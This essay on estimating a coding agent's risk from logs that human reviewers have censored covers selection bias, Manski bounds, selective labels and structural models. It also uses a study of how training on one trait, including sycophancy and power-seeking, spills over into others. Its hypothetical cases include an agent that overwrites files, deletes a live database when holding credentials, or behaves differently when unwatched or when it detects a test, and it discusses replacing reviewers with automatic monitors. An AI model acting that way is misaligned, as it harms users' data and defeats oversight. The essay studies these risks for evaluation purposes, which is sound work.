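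An analyst can usually see a lack of overlap in the log. If reviewers had stopped every shared-folder session, there would be none left to reweight. But data missing for hidden reasons look normal. Perhaps users phoned the reviewers to warn them about particular shared folders, and the reviewers stopped those sessions. If the agent would have overwritten a file in 5% of the 800 stopped sessions instead of 1.1%, the true overall rate is 0.55%, about twice the reweighted estimate, and the log is the same in both cases.

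If a language-model agent's log contains everything the agent had read when the reviewer stepped in, the reviewer's private reasons for stepping in can't bias an estimate of π(a | h). They can still bias a forecast of the rest of the session, because the reviewer may know what the agent is about to encounter, for example that the next folder holds the only copy of a customer's data.

Selection biases a forecast most when it depends on the action itself. Many agents propose a command and wait for approval. If the log keeps only the commands that ran, it omits the refused proposals, which the forecaster wants to count. An agent that proposed 120 overwrites and got approval for 20 would look the same as one that proposed 20 and got approval for all of them. Reweighting by situation can't correct this bias, but saving the refused proposals would.

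### Heckman's correction

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman proposed a correction for reasons that nobody recorded. His best-known paper on it appeared in 1979. The idea is to add an equation for how cases get into the record. In slightly simpler notation than that of Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, the model is

s* = γ·z + u,

y = β·x + e,

and y is on record only if s* is above zero. For wages, s* is a person's inclination to work and y is the wage. For the coding agent, s* could be how safe a session looks to the reviewer, and y the number of files the agent would change if the session ran to the end. The features z and x are on record, and γ and β are their effects. The error terms u and e stand for everything the equations leave out.

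If sessions that look worse than their features suggest also tend to change more files than their features suggest, u and e have a negative correlation. The completed sessions then change too few files for their features, and an ordinary regression on them gives the wrong answer. Heckman's model assumes that u and e follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, where u has a standard deviation of 1 and e of σ. Then

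E[y | recorded] = β·x + ρσ · λ(γ·z), with λ(v) = φ(v)/Φ(v).

Here φ(v) is the height of the bell curve at v and Φ(v) is the area to the left of v, so Φ(γ·z) is the chance that the case enters the record. The correction λ is about 0.80 for a session with a 50% chance of running to the end, but only 0.05 for one with a 98% chance. If σ is 10 files and ρ is −0.5, completed sessions that had a 50% chance change, on average, about four fewer files than such sessions would if nobody stopped any of them. For sessions with a 98% chance, the difference is about a quarter of a file.

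The analyst first estimates γ from all the cases, including those without an outcome, and computes λ for each. An ordinary regression of y on x and λ then gives β, and the coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. A statistically more efficient method estimates everything at once, but in 1976 one run cost $700 of computer time, against $15 for the two steps.

For this to work well, z should include something that affects whether a case enters the record but does not affect the outcome. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Without it, λ depends on the same features as the rest of the equation, and the regression can separate the two only because λ is curved. The curve is slight, and λ stays within 0.04 of a straight line as the chance of entering the record goes from 50% to 84%. The estimated effect of selection then depends on that small bend, and the shape of the bend comes from the assumption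 that the errors are normal.

Toomet and Henningsen simulated 500 cases in this range, with a true slope of 1 and a true correlation of −0.7. When selection depended on a separate variable, the estimated slope was 0.73, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.16, and the estimated correlation was −0.54, with a standard error of 0.15. When selection and outcome depended on the same variable, the estimated slope was 1.40, with a standard error of 0.45, and the estimated correlation was −0.13, with a standard error of 0.73, so they couldn't have told whether selection pushed outcomes up or down. When they made the variable's range ten times as wide, the estimates became precise again, still without an exclusion restriction. The data then included cases that were almost certain to enter the record and therefore needed hardly any correction.

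The results were worse when the errors weren't normally distributed. Toomet and Henningsen made the errors lopsided by squaring them, then fitted a related model with two possible outcomes to 1,000 cases. Even with a valid exclusion restriction, one intercept came out at −0.71, with a standard error of only 0.04, when its true value was zero. Without a valid exclusion restriction, the software usually failed to find a solution.

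The model is not identified if one drops both the exclusion restriction and the assumption about the shape of the errors. *Selection Without Exclusion* (Honoré and Hu, 2020) keeps only the assumption that the errors are independent of the features, and derives bounds that can be much narrower than earlier ones. For routine work, *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000), a survey of simulation studies, recommends checking how closely λ follows the other features before choosing an estimator. An analyst can also fix ρ at a series of values and see how much the answer changes.

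Good exclusion restrictions are rare. In one textbook analysis of women's wages that Toomet and Henningsen reproduce, family income and the presence of children affect whether a woman works but are assumed not to affect her wage. It is easy to doubt this, since people with high earning power tend to marry each other. (The textbook's solution was also not the best-fitting one. Starting the search elsewhere led the software to a better one.)

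In agent logs, reviewer workload may serve better. A reviewer with forty sessions to watch will stop a smaller share of them than a reviewer with five. If a scheduler assigns sessions regardless of their content, and the agent can't tell how busy its reviewer is, workload affects which sessions finish but not what the agent does. The owner only has to record which reviewer was watching which sessions.

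### Bounds that assume nothing about selection

The economist Charles Manski starts from the other end and asks what the data imply before anyone assumes anything about the missing cases. Missing outcomes are the first topic of Manski (2003), *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. Let c be the share of sessions that ran to the end, r₁ the overwrite rate in those sessions, and r₀ the rate the stopped sessions would have had if they had continued. The overall rate is then

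r = c·r₁ + (1 − c)·r₀.

For the coding agent, c is 10,000/11,000 and r₁ is 0.2%. The record contains nothing about r₀, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If none of the 1,000 stopped sessions would have led to an overwrite, the overall rate is 20 in 11,000, or 0.18%. If all of them would have, it is 1,020 in 11,000, or 9.27%. (This takes it that the reviewer always stepped in before an overwrite. If five of the stopped sessions already contained one, the lower limit would rise to 0.23%.)

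The gap between the limits is 1 − c, the share of sessions that reviewers stopped, so a record ten times as long with the same share of stops would leave the same nine-point gap. Manski noted in his *Acceptance speech* (2026) for a Frontiers of Knowledge award that researchers routinely report statistical imprecision, but it is minor here. With 20 observed overwrites, a 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 12 to 31, which moves the limits by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

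Anything narrower has to come from an assumption about the stopped sessions:

| Assumption about the stopped sessions | Overwrite rate for all 11,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.18% to 9.27% |
| At least as risky as the completed ones | 0.20% to 9.27% |
| At most ten times as risky | 0.18% to 0.36% |
| Both of these | 0.20% to 0.36% |
| Exactly as risky | 0.20% |

Most people would accept that the stopped sessions were at least as risky, because reviewers step in when something looks wrong. This could still be false, since an agent that keeps asking for help may look troubled but be unusually careful. The assumption raises the lower limit by less than 0.02 percentage points. Nearly all the narrowing comes from the factor of ten, which lowers the upper limit by almost nine points, and nothing in the log supports that number.

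The owner can at least see how much depends on it. If the stopped sessions were k times as risky as the completed ones, the overall rate is

0.2% × (10 + k)/11.

It is 0.36% for k = 10, 1.09% for k = 50, and reaches the limit of 9.27% at k = 500. Varying an assumption in this way is called sensitivity analysis, and it turns a vague worry about selection into a question reviewers may be able to answer: how much more dangerous were the sessions they stopped?

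All these figures describe what the 11,000 sessions would have led to if nobody had intervened. They don't account for an agent acting differently because it has no reviewer, or for the new combination of credentials and no supervision.

### Judges, lenders and reviewers

Court records have the same gap, because nobody finds out whether a defendant who was refused bail would have committed a crime if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation. The label is a case's outcome, and a human decision determines whether anyone sees it. This makes it hard to tell whether a program would decide better than the judges, because the outcomes of release are missing for the defendants they refused bail.

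Contraction is a method that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants, and we want to test a program that would release 80. We rank the 90 by the program's risk score, remove the ten riskiest, and count the crimes committed by the remaining 80, whose outcomes are all known. The result is approximate because the program might have released some of the ten defendants the judge jailed, but a lenient judge jails few. The judges must receive similar cases for the comparison to be fair, but the method allows them to base their decisions on information missing from the data.

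Contraction depends on disagreement among the decision-makers. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) deals with cases that every expert would decide the same way. Those cases have no recorded outcomes, so reweighting fails even if the data include everything the experts knew. The paper proposes treating the experts' shared decision as if it were the outcome. For the coding agent, this would mean counting a session as an overwrite if every reviewer would have stopped it, so the forecast could be only as good as the reviewers' judgement.

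Lenient reviewers can also tighten the bounds. Suppose two reviewers watched the coding agent, and a scheduler divided the 11,000 sessions between them at random:

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions assigned | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Sessions stopped | 55 | 945 |
| Overwrites in completed sessions | 16 | 4 |
| Range for the overall rate | 0.29% to 1.29% | 0.07% to 17.25% |

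Apart from chance differences, both halves of the sessions have the same underlying rate, so that rate must lie in both reviewers' ranges. The lenient reviewer's range lies inside the strict reviewer's, so the rate is between 0.29% and 1.29%, compared with 0.18% to 9.27% from the pooled data. This narrower range depends on random assignment and on the assumption that the agent behaves the same for both reviewers until one of them intervenes.

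The same data show what extra strictness achieves. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a theorem by Ben-Michael and colleagues about randomised trials of this type. One can't say how many mistakes either reviewer made, because nobody knows how many of the stopped sessions would have been harmless. But the number of harmless sessions is the same in both halves, so it cancels when we subtract one reviewer's mistakes from the other's. The strict reviewer stopped 890 more sessions and let through 12 fewer overwrites. So 12 of the extra stops prevented an overwrite and 878 were needless, or about 73 needless stops for each overwrite prevented. The sessions behind those extra stops had an overwrite rate of 1.3%, nearly seven times the rate in completed sessions. That is real evidence about k, although it doesn't cover the sessions that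 even the lenient reviewer would stop. (With only 16 and 4 overwrites to compare, chance could shift all of these figures a good deal.)

D'Amour first encountered selective labels as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. If a program rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had approved, the repayment data showed whether the program was right. If it approved someone the officer had rejected, there was no loan to check. An owner who wants to replace the reviewers with an automatic monitor has the same problem. The owner can run the monitor on the old logs and check the sessions it would stop that the reviewers let finish. But if the monitor would let through 300 of the 1,000 sessions that reviewers stopped, nobody knows how those 300 would have ended, so the share of all sessions in which it would miss an overwrite is uncertain by 2.7 percentage points.

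Pooling the records of two decision-makers reduces this uncertainty further than contraction does. Suppose a program would approve 60 of every 100 loan applicants. A cautious set of officers would lend to 38 of those 60, of whom 36 repay and 2 default. A more generous set would lend to 42, of whom 34 repay and 8 default. If we use only the generous officers' data, as contraction would, the program's defaults lie between 8 and 26. But we know from the cautious officers' data that at least 36 of the 60 repay, so at most 24 can default. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that using the larger count for each outcome gives the tightest bounds possible without further assumptions about the officers.

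Unlike a court or a bank, the owner of an AI agent can restore a stopped session in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and let the agent continue. Suppose the owner does this for 100 of the 1,000 stopped sessions, chosen at random, and the agent overwrites a file in three. The best estimate of r₀ is then 3%, which puts the overall rate at about 0.45%. Allowing for chance in the sample of 100, the overall rate lies between roughly 0.24% and 0.96%. The replays therefore remove about nine-tenths of the original range without any assumption about how the reviewers chose. They do assume that the sandbox responds as the real environment would and that the agent doesn't behave differently in a test.

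### Limiting how fast behaviour can change

If the owner wants to know about a kind of session that never occurs in the record, there are no lenient reviewers to learn from and no stopped sessions to resume. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, offer a method for such cases. They split the quantity they want to estimate into the contribution of situations where the recording policy could have taken the relevant action and the contribution of situations where it never did. Ordinary importance weights identify the first contribution. For the second, Manski's bounds allow any outcome from the lowest possible to the highest. Khan and colleagues narrow them by assuming that the average outcome μ changes only gradually from one situation to another. For any two situations x and x′ at distance d,

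|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

This resembles King and Zeng's inequality about two models that fit the same data, except that the limit applies to the truth instead of the models. The true value at an unrecorded situation must lie between μ(x_j) − L·d and μ(x_j) + L·d for every recorded situation x_j, where d is the distance between the two situations. Unrecorded situations never tighten each other's ranges, because a route through one of them is at least as long as the direct route from a recorded situation. The calculation therefore needs only the distances between pairs of situations.

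Suppose the interval between a reviewer's checks on the coding agent varied evenly from 0 to 20 minutes in the record. The overwrite rate rose steadily from 0.1% under constant watching to 0.3% at 20 minutes, averaging 0.2%. In future, 70% of sessions will be like those on record, and the other 30% will go 60 minutes between checks. The sessions like those on record contribute 0.7 × 0.2%, or 0.14%, to the overall rate. Without further assumptions, the rate in the other sessions could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 0.14% and 30.14%.

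If the rate changes by at most 0.01 percentage points per minute, as it did in the record, we can limit the rate for checks every 60 minutes. That interval is 40 minutes from the nearest recorded case, so the rate there is at most 0.3% + 0.4%, or 0.7%. The calculated lower limit is below zero, so the rate could be zero. The overall rate is then between 0.14% and 0.35%. If the rate can change five times as fast, the overall upper limit becomes 0.83%. If we also assume that the agent overwrites at least as often when checks are rarer, the rate at 60 minutes is at least 0.3%, which raises the overall lower limit to 0.23%.

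Khan and colleagues tested the method on data from Yahoo's front page, where the outcome was whether a visitor clicked on a featured article. Because the site had chosen articles at random, the researchers could discard some of the data to imitate a more selective policy, then check the forecasts against the discarded data. In the hardest case, 16.8% of the data points fell outside the imitated policy's coverage, and a fitted model that extrapolated to them overestimated the click rate. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 73.5% narrower than Manski's in this case, and 91.5% narrower in an easier case where 4.3% of the points lacked coverage. For the larger values of L, the bounds always overlapped the confidence interval from the full random data.

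L is hard to choose because the steepest change within the record gives only a minimum, and behaviour may change faster outside it. In a second experiment, based on a data set about yeast, values of 1 and 2 looked possible with small samples but conflicted with the data as the samples grew. Bounds with L between 3 and 5 contained the true value in at least 97% of the largest samples. But with L = 5, if two cases differed by 0.2 on a single feature, out of a possible 1, behaviour in one placed no limit on behaviour in the other.

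The smallest value of L that fits the record can be a poor guide to what an agent will do. The coding agent never deleted a live database in any recorded session, so its recorded deletion rate and the smallest L that fits are both zero. But the record fits equally well if the rate jumps from zero once the agent has credentials, nobody is watching and a database is in its way. A forecaster who set L to zero would conclude that the agent will never delete a database under any conditions.

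We also have to choose how to measure distance. In the example, we could measure the time between checks in doublings instead of minutes, if we think going from 10 to 20 minutes matters as much as going from 20 to 40. The steepest recorded change is then 0.14 percentage points per doubling. An interval of 60 minutes is about 1.6 doublings from 20, and the highest possible rate there falls from 0.70% to 0.52%. Both scales fit the record equally well. For yes-or-no features such as having credentials, Khan and colleagues warn that outcomes may differ so much between categories that only a very large L is realistic. With many features, nearly every situation is far from every other, so the bounds become loose. Estimating the bounds also takes more data. In the worst case, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much data with one feature and 4,096 times as much with ten.

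Khan and colleagues therefore suggest starting from what the policy has to achieve and asking how smooth the outcome would need to be, rather than choosing a value of L in advance. One of the Yahoo policies, for example, was certain to have a click rate of at least 4.5% if L was no more than 0.5. People who know the site can then debate whether 0.5 is realistic.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

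An owner who asks for the overwrite rate may reasonably feel that "between 0.18% and 9.27%" is no answer. An analyst can always get a single number by assuming enough, but conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he reports that some scientists are comfortable with bounds, but that many insist on exact predictions even when the assumptions behind them are fragile. The figure of 0.20% for the coding agent assumes that reviewers were no better than chance at picking out risky sessions, which is hard to believe because the owner pays them to do that.

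Manski calls reporting such numbers without their uncertainty "incredible certitude", and he calls one form of it "wishful extrapolation". He attributes it partly to incentives, since both the public and the scientific community reward strong findings. He also rejects the usual defence of choosing the simplest explanation that fits, because he knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Another advantage of weak assumptions is that people who disagree about nearly everything else can accept them.

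Wide bounds can also be enough for a decision. Suppose the owner could add automatic backups that make half of all overwrites harmless. The rate of harmful overwrites would then be between 0.09% and 4.64%, compared with 0.18% to 9.27% without backups. Both ranges cover the same stopped sessions, so backups would halve the rate whatever those sessions would have led to, even though the ranges overlap. Liu, Molinari and Velez likewise insist on comparing algorithms under the same assumption about the missing outcomes. Under some conditions, they can then construct an alternative to the current algorithm that is more accurate for both of the groups they consider, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

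Whether to remove the reviewer is harder to decide. Suppose reviewing costs $2 per session and an overwrite costs $1,000. The stopped sessions are 9.09% of the total, so the reviewer prevents between $0 and about $91 of damage per session. One rule for such cases, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best option. Keeping the reviewer wastes at most $2 per session, while removing it could lose up to about $89, so under this rule, the reviewer should be kept. But if the stopped sessions were at most ten times as risky as the completed ones, the reviewer would prevent at most $1.82 of damage per session, and removing it would always be cheaper. If they were eleven times as risky, the two options would cost the same.

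The owner's decision therefore depends on whether the right factor is below eleven, which a forecast of "0.36% at most" would not have shown. Manski's critics are right that the widest bounds often leave a practical question open, and Manski himself accepts that credibility is subjective, so two careful people may disagree about the factor of ten. But the decision depends on that factor, and in this case a hundred replayed sessions could largely settle the disagreement. There is nothing to replay for the unwatched session with credentials, so any limit on what the agent might do there has to rest on some understanding of why it acts as it does.

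## Do models of goals and reasons extrapolate better than flexible fits?

The owner of the coding agent could fit a flexible model to the record, such as a neural network that can reproduce almost any pattern. Or the owner could assume that the agent wants certain things, estimate from the record how much it wants each one, and work out what it would choose if it had credentials and no reviewer. Economists call a model built from preferences and constraints a structural model. Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that a flexible method searches a very large set of prediction rules for the best fit, whereas an economic model starts from a small set of rules that each have a clear meaning. The small set usually fits somewhat worse, but it gives a definite answer in situations where there are no data to fit.

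A definite prediction can still be wrong, because the same behaviour is consistent with different goals and the analyst has to assume part of the account. Only a test in a new situation can show whether the account is right. Economists have run several such tests on people, and researchers have begun to run them on language models.

### The Lucas critique

The classic argument for structural models comes from a paper about economic policy by Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The large forecasting models of the time had the form

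y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t),

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy (taxes, for instance), ε is chance and θ is a list of numbers fitted to past data. To compare two policies, economists changed x and kept θ the same. But θ summarises decisions that people make partly on the basis of what they expect. A new policy changes their expectations, and so it changes θ.

Inflation was the most important example. In the data, output was higher when prices rose faster, so governments seemed able to raise output by accepting more inflation. Lucas explained the pattern without assuming such a trade-off. A firm that sees its own price rise can't tell at first whether demand for its product has grown or all prices are going up, so it produces a little more in case demand has grown. Output therefore rises only when inflation is higher than firms expected. Suppose inflation has averaged 2%,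 so firms expect 2%, and each percentage point above that raises output by 0.5%. A single year of 4% inflation then raises output by 1%. If the government kept inflation at 4% permanently, a model fitted to such years would predict the same gain every year, but the gain would fall to zero once firms expected 4%.

The strength of the response can change too. In the same model, it is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level and σ² is the variance of the general level around the level firms expected. If the two variances are equal, the factor is one half. If general inflation becomes more erratic and σ² triples, firms learn to infer less from their own prices, and the factor falls to a quarter.

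Errors of this kind can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for investment by treating every tax change as permanent. A firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a much stronger reason to invest now. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that switching on a credit that comes often but never lasts would raise investment by

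(2 + 0.14 − 0.15) / (0.14 + 0.15) ≈ 7

times as much as the standard method implied. For a credit that lasts a year on average and returns after about five, the ratio was 4.5. (Both figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year. He expected a more realistic delay to reduce them.)

The models still forecast the next few quarters well, because forecasters kept refitting them and adjusting their predictions to correct for recent errors. They could therefore follow the changes in θ without explaining them. Lucas concluded that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Likewise, a behaviour model's accuracy in predicting a coding agent's next command in ordinary sessions is no evidence that it can predict what the agent will do in unfamiliar situations.

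His proposed remedy was to describe policy as a rule with parameters λ, and to learn how θ depends on them:

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ(λ), ε_t).

This means modelling what people want and what limits them, then recomputing their best choice under the new rule. In the inflation example, the economist keeps the firm's willingness to produce more for a better relative price, raises its expected inflation from 2% to 4%, and finds that output doesn't change.

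The remedy works only if the people affected know the new rule. If a government makes a series of unannounced decisions that follow no pattern, nobody can work out what people will expect, and Lucas thought no future model could predict their response. Bellot and colleagues' theorem about unspecified changes supports the same conclusion, since an agent that knows only that something will be different could expect almost anything.

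Keynesian economists disputed how much the critique mattered in practice. They tested whether policy changes had shifted people's behaviour, and generally attributed the joint rise of unemployment and inflation in the 1970s to other causes. The critique shows that fitted regularities can break, but whether and how badly a particular one breaks depends on how strongly people respond to the policy rule.

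When the reviewer leaves, a language model with fixed weights keeps the same full policy π, but the history it reads contains different evidence about supervision. A behaviour model that leaves out this evidence will have fitted parameters that depend on the reviewing rule, just as θ depends on λ. If the agent is careful with files because reviewers stop careless sessions, such a model will predict the same care in sessions where the agent no longer has that reason.

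### A railway that nobody had used

In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building a railway called Bay Area Rapid Transit, or BART. No commuter had ever taken it, so records of past journeys did not cover the choice that interested planners most. The economist Daniel McFadden used the opening to test his predictions. As he recalled in Access Magazine (2002), his team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, forecast how they would travel, and interviewed the 1973 sample again in 1975, when the trains were running.

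The standard tool at the time predicted the flow of travellers between two zones from the zones' sizes and the travel time between them. McFadden instead modelled each person's choice among options, which he described by attributes such as cost, time on board and walking time. In his logit model, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(v_i) / Σ_j exp(v_j),

where v_i is a weighted sum of the option's attributes. The weights come from choices people have already made between cars and buses. A train is then a new combination of minutes and money, and adding it to the model means adding one more term to the sum.

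The formula also assumes a way of combining features, which gives a third estimate of how often the coding agent would ask before risky database operations when unwatched. In a logit model, being unwatched multiplies the odds of asking by the same factor for files and databases. For files, the rate fell from 60% to 30%, so the odds fell from 1.5 to 0.43, a factor of 0.29. For databases, the watched rate was 90%, so the same factor reduces the odds from 9 to 2.6. The agent would therefore ask 72% of the time, compared with 45% and 60% under the two earlier rules.

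McFadden's team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of journeys to work. The actual share was 6.2%, while the official forecast had been about 15%. Access Magazine also reports that BART expected 258,500 riders in 1975 but had 131,400. Such overestimates were common. A 1989 study of ten federally funded rail projects, described in Transfers Magazine (2019), found that forecasts exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%.

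The model's accurate forecast for BART was partly luck. The model was off by four percentage points for people driving alone and by almost three for buses. McFadden admitted in Access Magazine that his team had been right partly "for the wrong reasons", because they overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport.

The problem is much more visible in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977), by his collaborator Kenneth Train. Train fitted a similar model to the choices of 771 commuters before BART opened and compared the model's predictions with the choices of another sample afterwards. In this model, ten more minutes of walking a day halved the odds of choosing an option. It predicted that 7.53% of commuters would walk to a BART station and take the train, but only 0.63%, or four people, did. Including those who reached the station by car or bus, the predicted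 BART share was 12.3% and the actual share was 6.8%.

Train looked for the cause of the overprediction. His logit model overpredicted the use of public transport by 37%, and two other models overpredicted it by 35% and 22%. Those two dropped the logit model's assumption that the ratio between the probabilities of any two options stays the same when a third appears, which is unrealistic if a train mainly draws passengers from buses. Some of the data were also wrong, because the walking times to bus stops came from a plan for 1980 that included more bus lines. The main error came from Train's assumption that the unmeasured features of walking to a train were the same as those of walking to a bus. No data from before the opening could have corrected this assumption, but a model fitted afterwards showed that something about walking to BART put people off, beyond the time and cost.

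A structural model can therefore extrapolate to new amounts and combinations of the attributes it contains, but not to an attribute it lacks. If the coding agent responds to some feature of unwatched database sessions that resembles nothing in its record, the model has no weight for that feature.

A flexible model can fail even on familiar attributes. It may predict most commuters' choices correctly and still imply that higher fares attract passengers. In an audit of two such models on standard travel data, the predicted responses went in the wrong direction in up to half of the test cases, and the models gave some probability to means of transport that were unavailable. A logit model with a negative weight on cost can't predict that higher fares attract passengers, and the analyst can give unavailable options zero probability by leaving them out of the set the model sums over.

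### Predicting a subsidy from families who never received it

Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor families if their children attended school, and a randomised experiment measured its effects. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Wolpin and Todd (2006) used the experiment to test a structural model of how parents decide about schooling and having children. They estimated the model without any data from after the programme began, predicted the programme's effects, and then compared them with the experimental results.

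Data on families who never received a school subsidy can be used to predict the effect of one, because the wage a child gives up by attending school already varies between families. Suppose a family has a weekly income of 100 pesos apart from the child's earnings, the child could earn 40, and the subsidy is 15. The family has 115 pesos with the child in school and 140 with the child at work. An unsubsidised family whose other income is 115 and whose child could earn 25 faces the same two totals. If parents care only about money and schooling, and the two families have similar tastes, they should make the same choice. The analyst can therefore predict the effect of the subsidy by looking up how often children in the unsubsidised family's position attend school.

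In general, if y is the other income, w the child's wage and s the subsidy, a subsidised family at (y, w) behaves like an unsubsidised one at (y + s, w − s). The theory thus matches a situation the record doesn't cover to one that it may cover. But if the subsidy is 50 pesos and the child could earn only 40, the matching family would lose 10 pesos by sending its child to work, and no such family exists. The analyst then needs further assumptions about the shape of parents' preferences.

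Wolpin and Todd's full model is more complicated because parents look ahead many years, but it uses the same variation in children's wages. Its predicted effects tracked the experimental ones. This is better evidence than the BART forecast in one respect, because the randomised experiment separates the programme's effect from everything else that changed at the time. But the case was favourable, because money was already a familiar part of the families' decisions and the programme's rules were clear to them, as Lucas required.

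### Forty-four groups of people and their lotteries

A single success doesn't show whether a flexible model would have done as well. Economists have made that comparison using experiments in which people state the certain payment they would consider as good as a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $10. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers.

The structural models were expected utility theory, in which people value each extra dollar less as the prize grows, and cumulative prospect theory, in which they may also misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The flexible methods were kernel regression, which predicts from similar cases, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the lotteries into groups and predicts one value per group.

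When the researchers trained and tested within the same pool, both flexible methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, but the advantage was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's. Liang reports that in several problems of this kind, economic models are nearly as accurate as the best flexible methods, so greater flexibility can improve accuracy only a little.

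The researchers then trained each model on one pool and tested it on another. They divided its error by the smallest error that any of the models achieved when fitted to the target pool itself, so a ratio near 1 is about as good as possible. Prospect theory and the random forest did equally well in their best cases, with a ratio of 1.02 at the 5th percentile, but the forest did much worse in its bad cases, with a ratio of 6.42 at the 95th percentile compared with 2.62 for prospect theory.

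For example, suppose the only lottery in the training data offers a 50% chance of $10 and otherwise nothing, and people value it at $3. Expected utility and a decision tree can both fit this exactly. Now suppose a new lottery pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility, with the curvature fitted to the first lottery, predicts about $10.90. The tree was trained on only one value, so it predicts $3, even though the smallest possible prize is $10.

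The theories had an advantage when the lotteries changed, but not when only the people did. In 30 of the pools, from a study of 30 countries, participants valued almost exactly the same set of lotteries. In an analysis of these pools alone, the ranges of transfer error for prospect theory and the random forest were indistinguishable. The forest did especially badly when trained on one of the three pools in which the prizes never varied. Under a simple rule based on this feature, the forest's estimated error was 5.47 times that of prospect theory after such training, and 1.43 times otherwise.

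For the coding agent, this means a theory has little to offer if next month's sessions involve new users with the same kinds of task, but could help a great deal if the tasks extend beyond the recorded range. However, prospect theory came out of decades of research on how people choose between gambles, and nobody has a comparably tested theory of a language model's goals.

Analysts can also use the 44 pools to forecast the size of the next extrapolation error. If a new pool comes from the same source as the others, its error will fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the past errors with a probability of at least 81%. If some kinds of pool may become up to twice as common, or half as common, the analyst has to reweight the past errors, and the guaranteed probability falls to 70%. With a factor of five, it falls to 18%. An agent's owner could therefore use earlier moves to new kinds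 of work to judge the next ordinary move, but there are no earlier cases to use when the reviewer is removed for the first time.

Theory and flexible fitting can be combined. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* first trains a neural network on artificial data from a structural model and then adjusts it to real data, so that even a partly wrong theory guides the network. This method predicted the prices of financial options substantially better than either approach alone.

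### Do language models respond to the structure of a choice?

The argument about Mexican families holds only if they treat two equivalent choices alike, which language models often fail to do. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested this with seven standard economic decision problems in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They described a model's behaviour in one setting and used the description to predict its choices in another with the same underlying structure. The predictions lost substantial accuracy, and the losses were systematic.

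This seems to conflict with Smolin and Wilder, who found that a single inferred belief still explained most of the variation in capable models' decisions after the format or subject changed. Both results may be right, since they concern different models, tasks and measures. Together they suggest that an analyst has to test whether a given model treats two versions of a choice as equivalent before using its decision in one to predict its decision in the other.

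### Predicting the side effects of training

Developers often want to know how training an agent further will change behaviour that the training doesn't target. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured these side effects, which they call spillover, among 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking and concern for the user. They strengthened one trait at a time in three language models and scored the change in all the other traits. To strengthen a trait, they used a written instruction, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning with the trait's score as the reward. On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one.

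Predicting the effects of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is different from forecasting a fixed agent in a new situation, because training changes the model's weights and so produces a new policy. An instruction leaves the weights unchanged, and its effects were easier to predict, since the spillover in one model had a correlation of 0.83 with the spillover in another. The coding agent's owner would face the harder problem of predicting a new policy with next week's version.

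For fine-tuning, the researchers compared several ways of predicting the spillover:

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with the measured spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning applied to the other models | 0.71 |
| A written instruction to show the trait, same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait, same model | 0.42 |
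| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on material that targets no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of the second trait on the first | 0.18 |

Measurements from similar experiments did best, and predictions based on reasons did worse. Claude Opus 5.5 could read the definitions of the traits and the test questions, and the researchers gave it various theories to apply, including one based on human personality. None of these theories clearly improved on its own judgement. Human psychology was sometimes a misleading guide. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable, but training the models to be cooperative made them less agreeable, less caring towards users, and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

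The comparison isn't quite fair to theories, though, because they had to predict from descriptions alone. The best predictor kept the same training examples, tests and judge and changed only the model, so it was closer to interpolation, and nobody could use it for an untried kind of training. Hunter and colleagues also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, and one language model scored all the answers, so small differences between rows mean little.

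Much of the spillover had nothing to do with the targeted trait. A forecast that ignored this trait and used the average effect of training on other traits had a correlation of 0.58, the same as for the written instruction. In one model, these common changes largely moved it back towards its version from before it was trained as an assistant, so almost any fine-tuning seemed to undo some of that training.

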